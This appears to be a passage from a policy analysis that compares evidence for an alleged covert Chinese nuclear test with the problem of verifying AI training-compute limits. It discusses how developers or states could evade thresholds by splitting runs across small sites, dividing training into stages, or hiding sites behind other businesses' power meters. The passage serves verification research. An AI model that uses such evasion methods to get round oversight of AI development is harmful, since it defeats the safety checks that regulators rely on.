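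China continues to deny the charge. Its Foreign Ministry again rejected it as "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" in February (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). In July, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) presented 30 years of the country's testing moratorium as a record of restraint and reliability. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted in mid-February that no other government had confirmed the American claim.

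### What one station can show

The recording comes from the IMS station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan, code PS23 (National Herald, *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*). NORSAR found that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, which can indicate an explosion.

A single station cannot establish this pattern reliably, because the slip on a fault during an earthquake produces strong S-waves in some directions and weak ones in others. At a station in a weak direction, an earthquake may look like an explosion. Other stations around the source would reveal the difference, but NORSAR had only one good recording.

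The signal was also weak, which Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, gave as another reason for doubt in an interview for *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). Noise makes a faint S-wave hard to measure. In 2012, the National Research Council put the threshold for Lop Nur, using stations in Kazakhstan, at magnitude 2.8, slightly above the magnitude of this event.

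A magnitude 4.8 earthquake near the test site in February 2022 was much easier to identify. If the two magnitudes were measured on comparable scales, its waves were about 110 times as large as those of the 2020 event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that recordings from central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of Chinese nuclear tests.

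Yeaw based his judgement on a comparison with past explosions and earthquakes. Dengler (2026), in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the Lop Nur tests of 1990 to 1996, so even the smallest produced waves about 140 times as strong as those of June 2020. If Yeaw's comparison relied on these tests, it applied a pattern from large explosions to a very small event.

The location is uncertain too. A one-second error in the time between the P-wave and S-wave arrivals shifts the estimated location by about 12 km. At a distance of 720 km, a one-degree error in direction shifts it by about 13 km.

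The CTBTO placed one event near 40.65°N, 89.22°E and the other near 41.08°N, 89.63°E. These points are about 59 km apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 km from the test site. Errors of several seconds and several degrees could account for that distance, so the coordinates do not rule out the site, but they give little support to Yeaw's claim that the signal came from there.

### Two signals 12 seconds apart

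Explanations of the second event conflict. Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion". SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an August analysis from a German research institute, suggests instead that an explosion caused the first signal and the collapse of its cavity caused the second. It argues that such a pair fits neither natural earthquakes nor typical mine blasts, but Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that earthquakes can also come in closely spaced pairs.

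The published American trace makes the collapse theory harder to accept. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes the seismologist Steven Gibbons, who noticed another signal from a similar direction about 10 seconds before the one the Americans treated as the explosion. If the Americans chose the right signal, the earlier one cannot be a collapse, because a cavity cannot collapse before the explosion. The collapse theory could still hold if the earlier signal was the explosion, but then the Americans based their comparison on the wrong signal.

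The CTBTO's coordinates also count against a collapse, since the cavity would have to be in the same place as the explosion. This evidence is weak because the error in each location may be as large as the distance between the two. A better test would be whether the first ground motion was inwards or outwards.

SWP also assumes that the cavity reduced the waves by a factor of 20 to 40. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a collapse within seconds, which would suggest the explosion had overloaded the cavity.

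### Nuclear or chemical

Even if the source was an explosion, seismic waves alone cannot show whether a nuclear chain reaction supplied the energy. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* quotes Yeaw's contrary claim that a supercritical chain reaction is "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs".

According to Ford, Yeaw himself said the signal was consistent with either a nuclear explosion of 10 tons or a conventional one of 5 tons. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, likewise told Science that a few to several tons of chemical explosive could have caused the signal.

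According to Fine Day Radio's *US reveals details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw argued in Geneva that the signal came from a single explosion, unlike typical mine blasts. This is a fair argument against an ordinary mine blast, in which workers fire many small charges in sequence, but it does not rule out a single chemical charge of a few tons.

SWP argues that a decoupled explosion of this magnitude would have been too large for a permitted chemical experiment. But the recording does not show that the explosion was decoupled. That assumption comes from the accusation itself, so it cannot also be evidence for the accusation.

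### How large the explosion could have been

If the source was a well-coupled nuclear explosion, the formula for small explosions in regions that transmit waves efficiently gives a yield of about 20 tonnes for magnitude 2.75. With the shallower slope of 0.75, it gives about 5 tonnes. Yeaw's estimate of about 10 tonnes assumes good coupling in hard rock. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at Middlebury College, puts the coupled yield at about 18 tonnes, while Osugi cites a NORSAR range of 3 to 15 tonnes.

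If the tester used a cavity, the true yield is the coupled estimate multiplied by the decoupling factor. The table uses a factor of 10 for poor decoupling, 40 for the upper end of the hard-rock range, and 70 for salt.

| Coupled estimate | Factor of 10 | Factor of 40 | Factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes (NORSAR, low) | 30 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes (Yeaw) | 100 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
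| 15 tonnes (NORSAR, high) | 150 tonnes | 600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |
| 18 tonnes (Lewis) | 180 tonnes | 720 tonnes | 1,260 tonnes |

Yeaw's and Lewis's estimates alone range from 10 tonnes with no cavity to 1,260 tonnes with the best decoupling, a 126-fold difference. Including NORSAR's lowest figure widens the range to 420-fold. Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing whether there was a cavity and how well it muffled the explosion, so a more accurate magnitude would reduce it only a little.

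The geology makes the largest values unlikely. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suited to decoupling because it is "built into a salt lake". But the National Research Council found no salt thick enough for this at the Chinese test site, and Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock.

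The council's finding is the better guide. A dry lake may have salt at the surface but no thick deposit below, and fully decoupling even a 400-tonne explosion in salt would take a cavity about 37 m across at a depth of about 830 m. A factor of 70 would be more plausible if the test took place in one of China's salt regions, but American officials place it at Lop Nur. Excluding the factor of 70, Yeaw's and Lewis's estimates for a decoupled test range from 100 to 720 tonnes.

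Building a cavity in hard rock to decouple a 400-tonne explosion would also be a major project. By the usual scaling, the cavity would need a volume of 14,000 to 26,000 cubic metres at a similar depth, and more if it were shallower.

DiNanno's phrase "hundreds of tons" fits the middle of the table, but he used it for tests that China was preparing, and it cannot be confirmed from the recording that the June explosion was this large. A coupled 10-tonne explosion and a decoupled 400-tonne one would look nearly the same at Makanchi. Scaling from Murphy and Barker's figures for 10 kt puts the corner frequency near 20 Hz for the coupled explosion and near 37 Hz for the decoupled one, but regional stations often record only up to about 20 Hz.

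The American chemical experiment that The Straits Times reported in September 2026 was in tuff, so it will do little to narrow the range for granite.

### What other searches found

Kitov reprocessed IMS data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with waveform cross-correlation, using 76 earlier events as templates to search an area of about 780 by 750 km around Lop Nur. This produced 30 candidate events, 12 on each of the first two days and 6 on the third. Twenty occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. and only one between midnight and 6 a.m., so Kitov attributes most of the candidates to open-pit mining and other industry.

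He does not say whether these hours are local or UTC. If they are UTC, the busiest period ran from 2 p.m. to 11 p.m. Beijing time, which fits a normal working day less well.

The search provides little evidence about the disputed signals. When Kitov carried it out, he knew the date of the alleged test but not the time, and he does not link any of the 30 events to 09:18. Analysts had not yet checked the computer's results. His method combines detections from different stations, so it would probably miss a signal that only one station recorded clearly.

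The templates also leave gaps, because each detects only events near the one it was taken from. Even if each covered a circle 10 km in radius, all 76 would cover only about 4 percent of the search area. Kitov appears to have taken the templates from events recorded since 2003, all later than China's last acknowledged test, so none would come from a known nuclear explosion.

A stronger event on the same day is easy to confuse with the disputed signals, although Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. At 10:38 UTC, the IMS recorded an event of magnitude 3.87 near 43.80°N, 86.77°E, with P-waves at 19 stations. It came 80 minutes after the two small events and was nearly 400 km from the locations the CTBTO gave for them. It was the only event in the area that day in the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin.

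Rodgers and Bermudez almost certainly describe the same event. They cite a US Geological Survey record of a magnitude 4.1 event at 6:38 p.m. local time (10:38 UTC). It was about 200 km from the test site and 10 km deep, so they think it was unlikely to be related to activity there.

The two CSIS researchers also compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur, taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant changes, but warned that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in this area without leaving a visible trace. Vehicles and equipment could also have come and gone in the three months between the images.

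Other images show new tunnels and drilling rigs 30 m tall. Renny Babiarz, an analyst who studies the site, told Science that China most likely dug two recent shafts for tests with a nuclear yield. SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian sites. The construction at Lop Nur suggests that China wants to be able to test, but it is weak evidence that China tested in June 2020.

### The case for believing the accusation

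Ford, who once held DiNanno's post, finds the American claims highly credible because he thinks they rest on secret intelligence as well as seismic data. DiNanno described the yields that China had planned, which seismic data could not have shown. Ford adds that the State Department had already raised concerns about Lop Nur in a report it drafted before 22 June 2020, with further information in a classified annex. The department also said in that report that China had often blocked data from its own IMS stations.

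In *Conscious Decoupling*, Lewis and Stein likewise inferred from DiNanno's wording that the United States had a human source or an intercepted message. Lewis thought China had a strong incentive to test because its 45 acknowledged tests had produced little data for modern computer models. When Brumfiel asked Yeaw whether the United States had more than the public seismic data, Yeaw declined to answer.

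These arguments make a Chinese testing programme more plausible, but they are weaker evidence about this particular event. The earlier report was written before the event, so it cannot be evidence that an explosion took place, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of secret information. Intelligence about a planned test would not prove that the test took place or that its yield matched the plan.

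An explosion might also have been an accident. Rodgers and Bermudez point to Coulomb-C, an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly released the energy of 500 tons of TNT. Because something similar could have happened in China, a nuclear explosion there in 2020 would not by itself prove that China meant to break the zero-yield standard.

### What could settle the question

The most useful seismic evidence probably already exists in China. China's earthquake administration runs a large network that is mostly closed to foreigners, and the geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets". Recordings from several directions could locate the source precisely and show whether the first motion was outwards in every direction. China could support its denial by releasing them if the source was an earthquake, but they would not show whether an explosion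 was nuclear.

Detecting radioactive gas could have helped answer that question, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection. Xenon-133 from June 2020 has since decayed, so only measurements made at the time could help. The United States has aircraft that collect air samples for this purpose, but officials have not said whether the aircraft found anything.

An inspection team could look for an underground cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface or by sending artificial seismic waves through the ground. The CTBT would first have to enter into force, and the inspectors would need a better idea of where to look. The largest permitted inspection area, if circular, would be only about 36 km across, too small to include both of the CTBTO's locations.

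If the device was inside a steel vessel, inspectors might still be able to estimate the yield and tell whether the chain reaction sustained itself, but China would have to give them access to the vessel. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes a method that measures gamma rays from the debris and from vessel walls that neutrons have made radioactive. Ford doubts that any vessel could contain an explosion of hundreds of tons, so the method would work best for a much smaller test.

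## AI training thresholds and training divided among sites or runs

Several laws and treaty proposals on artificial intelligence apply extra rules when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing. A developer could stay below these thresholds by dividing a large job among sites that train one model together, or among separate runs that the rules might not add together. Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold, because they let developers build more capable models with the same computing.

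### What training involves

Training a language model means setting the billions of numbers, called parameters, that its behaviour depends on. A computer feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of words and word fragments, called tokens.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP. A common estimate is

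FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Researchers often count the specialised chips used to train large AI models in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though training rarely uses more than about half of that. At 40 percent of that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and 1,000 would take nearly ten months. A limit on total FLOP therefore doesn't correspond to any particular size of building, because a developer can use fewer chips for longer.

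The first and usually largest stage of training is called pretraining. In later stages, developers refine the model, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems correctly. Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that an advanced model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments that want to control dangerous models therefore have a much better chance before training than afterwards.

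### What outsiders can see

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large site needs a lot of cooling as well as a large power supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how both become harder to detect as a site gets smaller.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
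| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

Cooling towers reveal the largest of these sites because the buildings can be only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

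Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, based on one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might be able to hide a site with 10,000 chips or more, but would have difficulty hiding one with 100,000.

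Electricity records are similarly weak for identifying small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Many of these are not used for AI. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15 percent. A serious search could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the other chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

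A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, running an existing one for customers or doing scientific work. Power use varies with the type of work, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that monitors would find it hard to classify the work from power measurements if a government were trying to deceive them. To learn whether a site is training a model, and how large the run is, monitors would generally need records from the developer or access to the site.

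### Training thresholds and cluster thresholds

A training threshold applies to the total computation used to train one model, while a cluster threshold applies to the chips in one place, whatever they are computing. A developer might exceed only one of them, because a small cluster can complete a large run if it has enough time, and a large cluster may be used only to run finished models.

The best-known legal limits are training thresholds, which impose requirements on large training runs but do not ban them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises them. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive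 order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until January 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the computing limits in four treaty proposals from 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The last two state their cluster limits in operations per second, which the table converts to H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second per H100.

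| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster limits (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 100, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 1,000, ban above about 100,000 |

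The thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000, mainly because nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit for that reason. Their limit would have prohibited training some models that are already freely available, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The proposed cluster limit is meant to make the ban enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would cover many universities and small companies as well as the largest developers. At 40 percent of full speed, a cluster of that size working alone would need about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. But it could reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in less than three weeks, so the limit supports the ban much better than it supports the monitoring rule.

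### Training one model at several sites

Developers have ordinary reasons to train a model at more than one site, so distributed training is not a sign of evasion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and that forecasts for 2030 reached 5,000 megawatts or more. Few places can supply that much power. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google had done the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company published the distances between the sites.

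In its simplest form, each site starts with an identical copy of the model and a different share of the training data. It trains its copy for a while, then sends the other sites the changes it has made to the parameters. A computer averages the changes from all the sites and applies the result to every copy, so that they match again:

new parameters = old parameters + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here Δ₁ is the change at the first site, Δₙ is the change at the last, and n is the number of sites. The sites repeat this cycle until training ends.

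In conventional training, the chips exchange corrections after every small batch of text, which requires extremely fast connections. Sites that merge only after many batches send far less data. Kryś and colleagues report that newer methods reduce communication by a factor of up to about 500, enough for training to run over ordinary internet connections.

Merging less often makes training less efficient, because each copy of the model learns only from its own data between merges and the copies drift apart. One site's changes may partly repeat or undo another's, so the averaged model improves less than it would have if the same computing had been done in one place. The loss tends to grow with more sites or longer intervals between merges.

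Suppose that a training run would occupy 100,000 chips in one data centre, and that dividing it among 20 sites would require 30 percent more FLOP. The 30 percent is an assumption, since the real loss depends on the model, the method and the connections. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 5 megawatts instead of 100, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. But with the same total number of chips, the run would take 30 percent longer, and the extra FLOP would bring it closer to a training threshold. Each site would also hold more than 300 times as many chips as Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities.

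Scher and Thiergart mention that sites of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. They expect companies to keep using a few large data centres as long as large runs are legal, because that is more efficient. If a treaty banned such runs, a government that wanted to cheat would have more reason to accept the lost efficiency, so monitors might have to watch fairly small sites too.

### The public record

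*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest training run over ordinary internet connections described by March 2026. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. That is about half the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, about 5% of the EU threshold and less than 0.5% of California's.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two earlier internet-trained models and with models that other developers trained in conventional data centres. The table gives results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25 percent.

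| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP (estimated) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
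| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly better on this exam than LLaMA-2-70B, which took nearly twice as much computing. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored lower, at 80.6 percent against 84.3. These results show that distributed training over the internet can produce a useful model of this size, but not how much efficiency it loses, because the two models learned from different data. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and better data could have helped the newer model make up for a substantial loss. To measure the loss, researchers would have to train the same large model on the same data twice, once over the internet and once at a single site.

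Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run without approval. Software tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and selected which to include. Kryś and colleagues call training by many independent contributors "decentralised" and use "distributed" for runs that one organisation coordinates across several sites. They worry that a fully decentralised run would have no central point at which a government could stop it. Covenant-72B was not fully decentralised, because participants exchanged their changes through one company's storage service and relied on a common system to choose among them.

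The evidence on much larger runs is unclear. Large companies have trained leading models across several sites, but probably with far better connections than the public internet. The runs over the public internet were much smaller. Kryś and colleagues consider it unclear whether training with little communication can keep up with the most advanced models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that, if distributed training continues to scale, the physical signs of the largest runs could become unreliable within a decade. Rahman concluded from simulations that cluster thresholds alone would not prevent large distributed training runs and that regulators would need additional safeguards.

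### Adding up separate runs and stages

When a developer divides one training run among sites, the total FLOP still goes into one model. It is less clear which FLOP to count when a model comes from several runs. In that case, the wording of the rule matters more than the ability to observe the sites.

A developer might use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and another 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, so the developer would have to add the two stages together. California's law likewise counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. A rule that covered only pretraining would miss this model, and more models as developers moved computing into the later stages.

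Another approach is to set a separate limit for later stages of training. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of their limit for new models. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, regardless of how much computing they use. This rule is closer to what regulators care about, but it would require testing the model before and after each change.

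Computing can also contribute to a model indirectly, through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model picks up some of the larger one's abilities. If the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the smaller one 10²⁴, a rule that counts only the smaller model's training gives a poor idea of what that model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) leaves distilled models out of its estimate of progress in training methods, because the computing in the final run explains too little of their performance. A rule that also counted the larger model's training would need to specify who is responsible when different companies train the two models.

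Enforcement becomes harder when a training run is spread among companies that rent out computing. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run so that each part stays below a reporting limit. They doubt that regulators could reliably detect the practice unless providers shared information, since no single provider would know the total.

A broader method is to account for all of a company's computing instead of individual runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company record the chip-hours and purpose of every job on its chips. Auditors would check the records, and the company would publish what share of its computing went into making models more capable. In one of their examples, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent when a company agrees to slow down. Dividing a run would not help the company, because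 the parts would still count toward the total.

With this method, auditors have to classify runs instead of adding them up, and a company could describe research on new capabilities as something else. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. The method also covers only the chips the auditors know about.

### How better methods erode a fixed limit

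Barnett gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Distributed training threatens the first condition, while better algorithms and data threaten both because they reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability.

Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of this change by combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability, C, depends on training computing, F, as follows:

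C = k log F + b

The constant k describes how much a model gains from more computing, and b describes the quality of the training method. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less computing. The measured values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so the factor is exp(1.77), or about 6.

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. At a sixfold improvement a year, it would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. After three years, the run would use about as much compute as Covenant-72B's training did. A job that needs 100,000 H100s at one site for a month today would then need fewer than 500. Its power demand would fall from about 100 megawatts to less than half a megawatt, far below the level at which satellites reliably detect data centres.

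The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

| Yearly reduction in computing | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

Ho and colleagues give an even wider range for their own estimate, from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could measure in only three families of models. The yearly reductions were 4-fold and 5-fold in two of the families and 20-fold in the third.

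The example may also exaggerate how quickly small runs catch up, because it assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical case, a new design saves about 10 percent of the computing at 10²⁰ FLOP but 75 percent at 10²⁵ FLOP. If this pattern is common, the required computing would fall more slowly as it approached the lower limits. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this.

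Recent figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggest that the erosion already affects the thresholds set in law. In December 2026, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included some of the most capable models available at the time of their release. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the figures count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Leading models can therefore fall below California's threshold even under a rule that adds up all the stages.

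backslashN calls this very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters, because small, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov's reading is compatible with the statement, and it matters for California's law, which covers a developer that has trained even one model above the limit. It does little to answer the worry about treaties, since a model below the limit can still be very capable. Anthropic has not said how many of its models fell below the EU's lower threshold.

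Computing power still matters. Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, partly because they can quickly adopt any better method of distributed training. Developers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, even when the final training run is small. A limit on single runs doesn't cover those experiments, which is a reason to count a company's total computing as well.

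Regulators could lower the threshold every year. If training became six times more efficient in a year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ to keep covering the same capabilities. Each cut would bring more harmless projects under the rules and require monitors to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would become impractical before the other parts of enforcement did, since it is easier to track new chips from the few factories that make them. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. The threshold could then be lowered more slowly, but the restriction would be hard to verify.

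A limit could instead apply to what a model has learned. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A developer would not cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit as they weaken one set in FLOP, because they would also lower the loss. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. Outsiders also can't measure loss remotely, so they would have to rely on the developer's figures or test the model themselves.

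## Where the comparison between hidden tests and divided training holds and fails

A nuclear tester who uses a cavity and an AI developer who splits a training run both try to stay below what monitors can detect, and both spend money and effort to do it. The comparison is weaker beyond that, mainly because the parts of a divided run combine into one large model.

### What earlier comparisons found

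*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of agreement: those that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, those that limit American and Russian missiles, and test bans. In each field, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure. For test bans that system was the IMS, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Baker cautions that there were few known attempts at serious violations, and that the public would not know about failures that were kept secret.

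Weaker systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and it missed secret ones built by Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The agency later gained wider powers, but Baker finds that it still learns of undeclared sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, which its inspectors then check. A small training site resembles a secret nuclear plant more than an explosion, so the IAEA's experience may be a better guide to AI than the seismic network's.

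Baker also compares the two fields. Uranium and AI chips both have lawful uses, inspectors of either could learn valuable secrets, and the violator might be a powerful state. But enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

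In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways to detect violations, with precedents and a possible evasion for each. Their precedents include the CTBTO's rules for on-site inspection and the use of commercial satellite images to spot new tunnels at Lop Nur. They warn that remote methods have important limits when a developer spreads its chips over several smaller sites.

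In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They think states could eventually become confident that others were complying. They limit this claim to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, though a patient developer might need far fewer chips.

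These works compare nuclear and AI verification in general. This section makes a narrower comparison, between a hidden test and a divided training run. Where no author is cited, the comparison is an inference from the evidence on nuclear testing and on AI training.

### Where the two problems are alike

A limit based on what sensors can detect encourages activity just below it. The American proposal of 1960 would have permitted any underground test with a seismic magnitude below 4.75, even a large one in a cavity. The proposed limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters leaves a similar loophole, and Rahman simulated a developer who uses it by building many sites of about that size.

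Evasion is also expensive. Rahman gave the simulated developer two years and 100-megabit-per-second internet connections, then looked for the cheapest hardware. The last column below shows how much computing at a single site would produce an equally good model.

| Training target | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
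| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP multiplies the cost by more than 120, whereas the volume of a cavity grows only in proportion to the yield. Much of that increase comes from the slow connections. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, used an amended version of Rahman's simulator with connections ten times as fast, and estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 298 sites. This estimate is probably better, because a developer who can afford the chips can easily afford the faster connections. Both estimates extrapolate far from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

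Each added site creates new evidence, as each added cavity does. Parshall calculated how many random inspections it would take to find at least one hidden site in the United States. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households. It would stand out on its own electricity meter because it runs day and night, while most businesses close at night. The developer would therefore hide it behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 places would qualify.

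If inspectors visit *k* of *N* possible hosts at random, each hidden site escapes with a probability of 1 − k/N. With *n* hidden sites, the chance of finding at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

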